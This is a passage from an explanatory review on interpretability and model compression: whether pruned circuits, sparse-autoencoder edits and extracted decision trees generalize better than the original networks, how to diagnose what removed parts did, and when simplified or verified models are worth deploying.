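The experiment also raises the question of whether a circuit that outperforms its model is a good circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores performance and match to the model separately, basing both scores on the circuit's faithfulness at a range of sizes. The performance score is the area under the faithfulness curve, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes, so higher faithfulness improves it even above 100%. The match score is best when faithfulness is exactly 100%.

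Suppose one circuit has a faithfulness of 130% at every size and another has 100%. The first performs better, but the second matches the network more closely. This is much like Zhou's distinction between accuracy and fidelity, except that the match here is only between averages.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Circuits in ordinary language models are often large and tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

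They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss when they set everything outside the circuit to its average over the training text. At any given loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

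Gao and colleagues chose each circuit for its performance on the task and did not require it to copy the model's mistakes, so a circuit could outperform its model. However, they chose and scored the circuits on the same kinds of prompt. Their main out-of-distribution experiment used a circuit to predict where the unpruned model would fail, and the main text gives no scores for the circuit itself on those inputs.

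The prediction concerned a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether this average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the circuit correctly detects a nested list. Two among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, so the circuit wrongly treats the list as flat.

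The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could also make the model add an extra closing bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results are good evidence that the circuit describes how the model works. They also suggest that the circuit would fail on the same inputs, because it contains the flawed averaging step.

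Deleting more parts of Gao and colleagues' circuit could not correct the flaw, because the algorithm needs a step that it lacks. Huang and colleagues' bracket program avoids the same problem by dividing by the share of start markers, which cancels out the length of the input.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still said that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was difficult. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models to mirror the internal activity of an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the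 other mark.

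## Finding out what the removed parts were doing

A simplified version sometimes generalizes better than its network because the removed parts carried a shortcut. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) switched off 55 internal features of a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by their gender. Its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Removed parts can also lower a network's score for other reasons, and sometimes the improvement comes from the ablation itself.

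### Five possible functions

A removed part may have had any of five functions, each with its own sign.

| Function of the removed part | Sign |
|---|---|
| Storing training examples | Run alone, it does well on the training examples but poorly on new ones from the same source |
| Accumulating numerical error | The network's errors increase with the number of steps, and rounding its internal values also reduces them |
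| Using a shortcut | Changing the shortcut feature changes the network's answers even though the correct answers stay the same |
| Opposing or moderating an answer | Removing it raises the score on one task but makes predictions worse elsewhere |
| Serving inputs that the test did not cover | Removing it changes little on the test but causes errors on another kind of input |

The memorized answers in the modular-addition network and the drifting states of recurrent networks both hurt generalization, but neither is a shortcut. So better generalization alone doesn't show that a simplification has removed a shortcut.

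Removing a shortcut doesn't always help. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) studied image networks that rely on texture-like patterns to recognize some classes. The networks did better on these classes than on others when photographs were altered but kept their texture, and worse when the images were drawings or other renditions, which lose the texture. A simplified version of such a network without the shortcut could therefore do worse than the network on the altered photographs and better on the renditions.

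### The procedure

Five steps can usually tell the functions apart.

1. Collect the inputs on which the two models disagree and look for what they have in common.
2. Restore the removed parts one at a time to see which ones bring back the network's errors.
3. Run those parts alone, with the rest of the network ablated.
4. If they seem to use a particular feature, change that feature in the inputs without changing the correct answers.
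5. Retrain the network on data where the feature is missing or uninformative, and see whether the gap between the two models closes.

### Collecting the disagreements

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) carried out the first step on a large scale. They trained 30 ordinary image networks and 30 pruned ones, took each group's most common answer for each image, and collected the images on which the two answers differed. Taking the most common answer filters out much of the disagreement caused by random seeds. The method also works on unlabelled images.

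On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But the pruned and unpruned groups of networks gave different answers on 10.3% of the test images. These images were hard for the unpruned networks too, which classified only 39.8% of a sample correctly.

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which ones the networks had disagreed on. The participants judged that 44% of the disputed images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. For 20% of the disputed images and 9% of the others, the official label was wrong or the image didn't show enough to confirm it. A researcher should first set aside images with wrong or unconfirmable labels, because a model that switches to a wrong label has not corrected a mistake.

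Individual prompts matter as well as averages when comparing a circuit with the full model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts, where its faithfulness can be far above 100% or below zero.

### Restoring parts

The indirect-object circuit also shows why the second step is useful. The circuit outperforms the whole model on prompts where both names occur twice, such as "Anna and Tom arrived at the office, and Anna was early. Tom handed the keys to". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* traced the circuit's advantage to the ablation.

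Some heads detect repeated names, and others use this information to keep the model from choosing a repeated name. In the whole model, the second "Anna" and the second "Tom" both reach the detecting heads. The original prompts repeated only the wrong name, so the researchers who found the circuit kept only the connections from that repetition. On the new prompts, the ablation removes the connections from the second "Anna", so the circuit can detect only "Tom" as repeated and always suppresses the wrong answer.

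Restoring the connections from the repeated right name removes the advantage. These are the logit differences, where higher means a stronger preference for the right name:

| Occurrences of the right name | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with connections restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Two occurrences required restoring 10 connections, and three required 20. The removed connections lowered the score on prompts that the original test did not cover, but they were part of how the model handled those prompts and did not carry a shortcut.

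The values that replace a removed part can also create a false improvement. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for heads that harm a language model's answers by copying a repeated name. If the replacement values come from a prompt with a different name, they can add that name as a competing answer, which may itself change the score. The paper therefore also used replacements that carried no particular name, built from one group of prompts and tested on another.

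Removing random parts, the control described earlier, is a stricter test if those parts are about as active as the selected ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), switching off nine selected features lowered a language model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The same comparison works when removing parts improves performance.

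Restoring a part to the simplified version can give a different result from removing it from the whole network, because networks often contain backups. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the indirect-object circuit, reports that ablating all three of the main heads that copy the right name to the output reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Someone who only removed parts from the whole network might conclude that these three heads hardly matter. It is therefore worth both removing and restoring parts, singly and in groups.

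### Running the removed parts alone

Sharma and colleagues used the third step to study LASER, which improves a language model's answers by removing the smaller components of some weight matrices. When they kept only the components that LASER removes, the model often gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong country. With all the components in place, it tended to give a common, generic word. They propose that the larger and smaller components favour different answers, so removing the smaller ones resolves the conflict.

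They describe this evidence as anecdotal, and it doesn't show that the removed components carried a shortcut. In some cases accuracy improved while the loss got slightly worse, which can happen when a simplification removes something that moderated the model's confidence.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a cleaner example in a very small model trained on noisy labels. The noise ended up in a single component of a weight matrix, and removing that component usually lowered the error on clean labels. In some set-ups, though, that component was not the smallest, so dropping the smallest one could miss the noise and remove something useful.

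### Changing a feature and retraining without it

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is a good example to follow for the last two steps. It uses images with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image.

They then shuffled one half of each image among the test images and left the other half in place. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect, so the networks had ignored the vehicles completely. The vehicles were learnable, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

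A researcher who suspects a shortcut can shuffle the feature it relies on for both the original network and the simplified version. If the removed parts carried the shortcut, shuffling will hurt the original network more. Retraining the network without the feature then measures how much of the generalization gap between the two the shortcut explains. If the retrained network does as well as the simplified version, the shortcut explains the whole gap. If part of the gap remains, the removed parts probably had another function too.

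### Parts that oppose an answer

Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that work against the right answer on indirect-object prompts. Like the main copying heads, these "negative" heads attend to a name, but they lower its score instead of raising it. Removing their direct effect on the output raises the logit difference considerably.

Wang and colleagues suggest that such heads let the model hedge. Suppose a model chooses between two names and is right 95% of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 99%, its average loss is 0.24. If it gives its choice 90%, its average loss is 0.22, because its mistakes add much less to the loss. Both versions are right equally often, but the overconfident one scores higher on a test that measures logit difference.

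McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does in ordinary text. They found that it mostly prevents unhelpful copying, in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

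To test this explanation, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head did except this mechanism, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. When they ablated the whole head, the model's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, which shows that the head is useful overall.

The head looks harmful on indirect-object prompts because the right answer there is always a name that has already appeared. The head lowers that name's score, but usually not enough to change the model's first choice. GPT-2 small already prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of the original prompts, so removing the negative heads can correct at most 0.7% of those choices, and the rest of the improvement is greater confidence in choices that were already right.

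Copy suppression also complicates restoring parts. If a researcher ablates the main copying heads, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right name's score by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery from that ablation to the negative heads.

More recent work suggests that such trade-offs are common. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found small sets of attention heads in various language models whose removal improves performance on a particular task. It also proved, for a simplified model trained on two tasks with conflicting features, that training concentrates those features in particular heads. Removing these heads improves performance on one task and harms it on the other, even though training had found the best solution for both together.

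*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off a few attention heads in a 15-billion-parameter model produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions on one code-completion task. In smaller models, switching off a few hundred heads made every correct prediction wrong and corrected no wrong ones.

### Parts that the test does not exercise

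Parts that serve inputs outside the test are the hardest to identify, because nothing in the test would reveal them. Hooker and colleagues found that the harm from pruning was concentrated in a small share of classes, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Their pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and other corruptions.

*UniComp* (2026) compared 17 combinations of compression method and language model. Combinations that kept more general performance also tended to keep more truthfulness, with a correlation of at least 0.73. For safety the correlation was −0.04, so a good score on ordinary tasks was no evidence that a compressed model had remained safe. Such losses can only be found by testing kinds of input that were not used to choose what to remove.

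### Removing a shortcut by hand

Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, removes shortcuts without any examples where the shortcuts fail, whereas De Moura Matos and colleagues' pruning needed such examples in its training data.

SHIFT relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the original network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. These directions, called features, are usually easier to interpret than individual neurons.

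Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the training labels equally well. They found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy and looked at the text that activated each one and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language, and set them to zero.

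The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The paper gives the share of answers that match the person's profession, P, and the share that match what gender alone would predict, G. Accuracy is therefore P + G − 50% for the half of the test set that fits the training pattern, and P − G + 50% for the other half.

| Classifier | All four groups | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
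|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier did far worse than guessing on people who didn't fit the pattern, as one would expect if it mostly used gender. Removing the features raised its accuracy on these people by 60 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on the others by about 7 points, and an in-distribution test would have shown only that drop.

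The last row serves as the retraining step. A classifier trained on data where gender is uninformative does about as well as the best SHIFT version, so the shortcut accounts for nearly all of the gap. The 4.6 points gained by retraining after the removal count as refitting.

Picking features by human judgement worked as well as picking them with labelled data. When Marks and colleagues instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy was again 88.5%. The method failed with neurons because hardly any were interpretable enough to judge. Even using the balanced data to pick 55 neurons gave an accuracy of only 75.5%.

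This is strong evidence that people can remove a shortcut they recognize, but the test was easy because gender is a familiar concept with obvious words attached to it. A shortcut such as a faint noise pattern from one brand of camera might activate features that no one can name. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a shortcut could remain in the part they missed.

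*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the profession task with a faster way of finding the relevant features. This method used fewer features than SHIFT and reached similar, sometimes slightly better, accuracy. Researchers have also turned the task into a standard benchmark for autoencoders. As *Aligned Training* (2026) describes, an autoencoder scores well if setting its gender features to zero improves the classifier on balanced data.

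*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is less encouraging. It switched off single features in a network that recognizes aircraft, and the correct class's score fell by only 0.098 on average, much less than when the researchers blurred parts of the image. The network's evidence was spread over many features and positions, so testing one feature at a time could wrongly suggest that none of them mattered.

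Features can also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature found by one autoencoder from an image network and, separately, the most similar feature found by an autoencoder trained with another seed. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the network's output for only 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the set-up. A researcher who believes that a particular feature carries a shortcut should therefore check that the result holds with a second autoencoder.

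### Why simplification can keep the shortcut

In SHIFT, people decided what to remove. An automatic method that looks for the smallest adequate version of a network may instead keep the shortcut, because shortcuts are often simpler than the features researchers want.

Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes. In one dataset, every input predicted the class perfectly, but one input needed only a single straight cut to separate the classes, while each of the others needed several. Trained networks used only the simple input, even when there were 249 complex ones.

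The preference persisted in another dataset, where the simple input could give at most 95% accuracy and each complex input could give 100%. The networks relied on the simple input alone and scored about 95% on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple input from the training data, networks of the same kind reached 100%. Simplifying the original networks could not have made them use the complex inputs, because they had never learned to.

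Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network prefers the shortcut. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A description consists of a rule plus the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly, so its expected length, apart from a constant that is the same for every rule, is

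L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed for corrections. With few examples, L matters most and simple rules win. With many examples, D matters most and accurate rules win.

Suppose that there are three possible rules, with these invented costs:

| Rule | L | D | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
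|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 6,100 | 300,100 |
| Right feature | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 51,000 |
| Every available cue, including unreliable ones | 11,000 | 0.01 | 11,010 | 11,200 | 21,000 |

The shortcut is the preferred solution up to 3,600 examples, the right feature from there to 250,000, and the combination of all cues beyond that. More data therefore helps at first, because it justifies learning the right feature, but it can hurt later, when it also justifies learning complicated cues that hold only for the training sources.

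Marty and colleagues tested this on networks that sorted images of handwritten digits into low and high. Colour was a simple but unreliable cue, while small watermarks, which differed between data sources, were complicated but highly predictive. In one experiment the networks switched from colour to the shape of the digit as the training set grew, and in another they switched from shape to watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

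The account assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, which is rarely true of real data. Still, it may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the better inputs. The networks had enough data to learn the complex inputs when those were the only ones available, but perhaps not enough for the inputs' greater accuracy to outweigh their complexity when a simple input was already 95% accurate.

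Marty and colleagues studied training, but a similar trade-off arises when a method looks for the smallest version of a network that still matches the original on a sample of inputs. If the sample is small, or the shortcut fails on few of its inputs, keeping the right feature may improve the match too little to justify the extra parts. This fits Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that pruning BERT kept word matching and removed the heads that corrected it. A method is also more likely to remove the right feature if it keeps only strong signals, since networks can represent complex features weakly.

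If the network has instead learned complicated but unreliable cues, as it might from a very large training set, the same preference for small versions could remove those cues and keep the right feature. So whether simplification helps or hurts depends partly on which of the network's features is most complicated.

### A worked diagnosis

In an invented example, a network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital treats most of the severe cases, and its portable scanner leaves a metal tag visible in the corner of the image. A researcher prunes 12 groups of neurons from the network. On new scans from the same hospitals, the pruned version is right 93% of the time and the original network 96%. On 1,000 scans from a third hospital, where tags appear on scans of all kinds of patients, the pruned version is right 84.0% of the time and the original 78.0%.

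The researcher first collects the 140 scans from the third hospital that the network and its pruned version classify differently. The pruned version is right on 100, 70 of which show a tag. The network is right on the other 40, 30 of which are of children, although children account for only 50 of the 1,000 scans.

She then restores each group of neurons to the pruned version, one at a time, and also runs each group alone. Three groups stand out:

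| Group | Accuracy at the third hospital after restoring it | Behaviour when run alone | Likely function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.0% | Predicts pneumonia for 92% of scans with a tag and 9% of those without | Using a shortcut |
| 7 | 86.6% | Right on 84% of children's scans and 55% of adults' | Serving inputs that the test did not cover |
| 9 | 82.4% | Right on 98% of training scans and 52% of new scans from the same hospitals | Storing training examples |

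Restoring any of the other nine groups changes accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

To check the suspected shortcut, she adds and erases tags at random in the new scans from the first two hospitals. The network's accuracy falls from 96% to 81%, while the pruned version's falls only from 93% to 92%. She then crops the tags out of all the training scans, trains a new network and prunes it in the same way. At the third hospital, the new network scores 85.0% and its pruned version 84.2%.

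The tag therefore explains all of the pruned version's original lead. Once the network can't use the tag, pruning does slightly more harm than good. It still removes some memorized examples, but it also removes the neurons that handle children's scans. The researcher had chosen what to prune using scans from the first two hospitals, which included almost no children, so those neurons had seemed unnecessary.

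According to the table, she could also prune the original network again but keep group 7, which would give 86.6% on these 1,000 scans. But she found that group using the same scans, so she needs new ones from the third hospital before she can rely on that figure.

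## Deciding whether to deploy the simplified version

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extracted a 31-node decision tree from a network that plays a simple version of the video game Pong. Both the tree and the network had perfect scores in test games. But when Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses, their software found a starting position from which the tree can lose and the network does not. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, and then the proof succeeded. Nobody knows whether the network loses from some other position.

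The choice between the network and its simplified version depends on more than accuracy. An operator might accept a slightly less accurate model because it comes with a proof, or reject a more accurate one because it fails on one group of inputs, as the pruned X-ray network did on scans of children. The operator can also use the simplified version alongside the network.

### Four uses

The evidence to collect depends on what the simplified version is for.

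| Use | What the evidence must show | Fidelity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the network | It does well enough on every kind of input it will meet, including rare ones | None |
| Running beside the network and flagging disagreements | The flagged inputs include many of the network's errors and not too many false alarms | Below 100% |
| Restricting the network's actions | Every allowed action is safe, and at least one is always available | None |
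| Guiding repair of the network | The network really has the fault, and does better on new inputs after the repair | High where the fault lies |

Flagging disagreements can be worthwhile even if neither model is very good. In the invented promoter example, the network and the extracted rules disagreed on 1,300 of the 10,000 sequences from the second species. If an expert settled all of those correctly, overall accuracy would rise from the network's 80% to 89%. But the expert would not review the other 8,700, and both models were wrong on 1,100 of them. A perfect copy of the network would flag nothing, and even an imperfect model extracted from it is likely to share many of its errors, so a separately trained model may be a better check.

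A restriction can be a single rule, such as one that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open, so it doesn't have to be a good policy. A proof that a tree is safe when it acts alone isn't enough to justify using it as a restriction, because the network may steer the system into states that the tree would never have reached. The proof has to cover those states too.

The simplified version is useful for repairing the network only if it shares the network's faults. Marks and colleagues' SHIFT worked because the gender features they switched off were the ones the classifier used. The Pong tree would have been a bad guide because its fault arose during extraction, so someone who changed the network to correct that fault would have changed something that worked. Running the network on the input that defeats the tree is an easy way to check whether the two share a fault.

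Repairs can also do damage. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removes about 3% of a language model's parameters to make unsafe answers less common. Removing them over several rounds, and searching for the best ones to remove each time, balanced safety and usefulness well. Removing 3% uniformly in one pass lowered the model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70 and improved safety modestly.

### Extracting a tree that a computer can check

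Bastani and colleagues call their method VIPER. It resembles Verma and colleagues' search for racing programs, but it also takes account of how much is at stake in each state. The weight of a state s is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a and then lets the network continue, and V(s) is the total if the network chooses the first action too. Suppose the network would collect 100 points from a certain state. If the worst action there still leads to 99 points, the state has a weight of 1. If the worst action leads to 20, the weight is 80.

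The method has four steps.

1. Run the network and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Draw a sample of the recorded states, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight, and fit a decision tree to the sample.
3. Run the tree, record what the network would have done in each state that the tree visits, and add these to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

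The weights matter because ordinary fidelity can be badly misleading for agents. Bastani and colleagues proved this with a task of T steps in which the network earns T. A policy that makes the network's choice at every step but one earns nothing, while another that differs from the network at every step but one earns T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1.

The weights also keep the trees small. To get a perfect score on the Atari version of Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. These are the results on four tasks, where cart-pole means balancing a pole on a moving cart and half-cheetah is a simulated running robot:

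| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far inputs can change before the action changes, at five states |
| Simple Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never loses |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The scores on the first three tasks are the highest possible. No tree beat its network, and none of the tests was out-of-distribution, so the argument for using these trees rests on the proofs, not better generalization.

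The case for deploying the larger trees doesn't rest on readability either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always look up the rules behind one action of a VIPER tree but cannot work through a deep tree themselves. The trees are also larger than they need to be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance, and proposes optimizing a tree directly instead of imitating a network.

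### What the proofs covered

The proof for simple Pong covers every position in which the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed above a fixed minimum. There are infinitely many such positions, too many to test individually. But the game's physics and the tree both consist of straight-line pieces, so a standard solver, Z3, can search all the positions together for any where the ball gets past the paddle. The search took under five seconds.

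The fault occurs in a position with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. Such a fault can easily go unnoticed in test games. Bastani and colleagues scored the network on 50 games, and even 50 perfect games are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6% at 95% confidence. Making the paddle slightly longer also removed the fault, so it is sometimes possible to change the equipment instead of the policy.

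The cart-pole proof is much weaker. It covers ten steps, but a full score requires 200. It also replaces the pole's true motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that the system settles at its goal. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite their perfect scores, because the score only required the pole to stay above a certain height. Since the network had never learned to be stable, they extracted a new tree from a classical control method designed for stability, and proved that this tree is stable in a small region around the goal.

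The researchers had no model of Atari Pong's physics, so they could only measure how far the inputs can move before the tree changes its action. This took under three seconds per state. For a neural policy with the same inputs, a leading verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. These times are from 2018, and current tools may have narrowed the gap.

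### Guarantees from size alone

A compressed network's small size gives another kind of guarantee. If it has q adjustable numbers with r possible values each, there are only r^q possible networks of that form. With enough training examples, it is unlikely that any of them would fit the examples by luck and then fail on new ones.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, turned this into a bound. Suppose that the compressed network's output scores are within γ of the original's on all m training examples. Then, with high probability,

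error of the compressed network ≤ L + C √(q log r / m)

where L is the share of training examples that the original gets wrong or gets right by a margin of γ or less, and C is a constant. With 1,000 numbers of 16 possible values each and 60,000 examples, the square root is about 0.21.

Arora and colleagues note that their bound applies to the compressed network, not the original. The two networks have to agree only on the training examples, so the original could behave quite differently on other inputs. This is only a weak reason to deploy the compressed version, because *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the bounds to the original network. The earlier restriction therefore came from the method of proof.

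The guarantees are also very loose. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) deleted all but 1.5% of the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits and could guarantee an error rate below 46%. For a pruned network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, they could guarantee an error rate below 96.5%. Guessing would give 99.9%, and the pruned network's measured error rate was about 40%. A test on 10,000 new photographs would measure that rate to within about one percentage point, which is far more useful for deciding whether to deploy the network. Zhou and colleagues say their bounds are far from tight and present them mainly as evidence that compressibility and generalization are connected.

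These bounds, like the rest of classical learning theory, cover only in-distribution data. They therefore can't support the claim that the simplified version does better out-of-distribution, which is the main reason to consider deploying it.

### Starting with a readable model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) makes the best-known case for deploying simple models. Rudin argues that a network would be unnecessary if an explanation always agreed with it. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about the network on those inputs, and a defendant or patient can't tell whether their case is one of them. She concludes that people should use a model they can read for such high-stakes decisions.

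Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that readable models are often no less accurate than other models when the inputs are already meaningful, like a person's age or number of previous offences. In one example, a short list of if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that US courts use.

This is a good argument for simple models but not for extracting them from networks. If rules fitted directly to the data do just as well, the network was unnecessary, as it seems to have been for the DNA promoters that Ortega classified without training anything. Extraction is worthwhile when a direct search for a simple model fails, as it did for Ginn and colleagues' transducers and for the racing programs that finished unseen tracks. Rudin's reply is also less convincing for photographs and free text, where a single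 pixel or letter means very little.

### Turning networks into verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, make the much more ambitious proposal that powerful AI systems should come with proofs that they meet a specification. Large networks are too complicated for this, so one route is to let a network learn a task, extract what it has learned as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of this work. People would not have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a short, simple program can check the proof.

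Finding proofs has since become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. While constructing them, Claude found hundreds of errors that automated testing had missed, much as the solver found the fault in the Pong tree.

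But these libraries are ordinary software, and no published work seems to apply the new methods to programs extracted from networks. Machine-checked proofs about extracted models are still small, such as those for Bastani and colleagues' trees and for Michaud and colleagues' program that adds ten-bit numbers. The main obstacle is extraction, which failed on almost half of Michaud and colleagues' simple tasks.

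Specification is the other obstacle. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. But they stress that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that choosing these well is now the difficult part. For example, the proofs for the 123 libraries, as OpenNET describes them, rule out crashes only for code compiled for one family of processors, RISC-V, and for inputs of up to 64 megabytes. Except for one compression algorithm, they don't show that a library gives the right results.

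For many networks, nobody could write the specification. A programmer can define what it means to add two numbers, but not what a tumour looks like on a scan, which is why people train networks to find tumours. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is most convincing where the requirement is easy to state but the behaviour is hard to program, as with a robot that must not fall over.

### What a smaller model loses

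Hooker and colleagues measured how unevenly compression does harm. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, they tested whether compression changed accuracy by more or less than it did on average. They also tried quantization, which keeps all the weights but stores them with fewer digits.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes that changed significantly more or less than average |
|---|---|---|
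| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits (two methods) | 76.1%, 76.5% | 144, 119 |

Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold for each class, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance. The figures for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning are therefore barely distinguishable from no effect. Heavy pruning had a clearer effect. Some classes did better than average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain, and the harm fell mainly on unusual and difficult images. Hooker and colleagues suggest that quantization may be the better choice for sensitive tasks.

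Language models also change more than their average scores suggest. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites measurements in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse after quantization, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. If 10% of answers switch and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, then 6% of the answers became wrong and 4% became right. The paper also cites a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers to questions about social groups switched between biased and unbiased. Answers the model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

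Pruning looks even worse. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), it lowered trustworthiness in most of the models tested, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's robustness fell by nearly 10%. Removing two weights from every group of four did more harm than removing any four from every group of eight. Removing weights without such a pattern does less harm but hardly makes the model faster. The paper therefore advises against using pruned models where trustworthiness matters.

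In its review of earlier work, *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can make a model refuse requests more or less often, and that storing weights in 4 bits sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness. Some of the reported differences may come from how the tests are run, a problem that *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) discusses.

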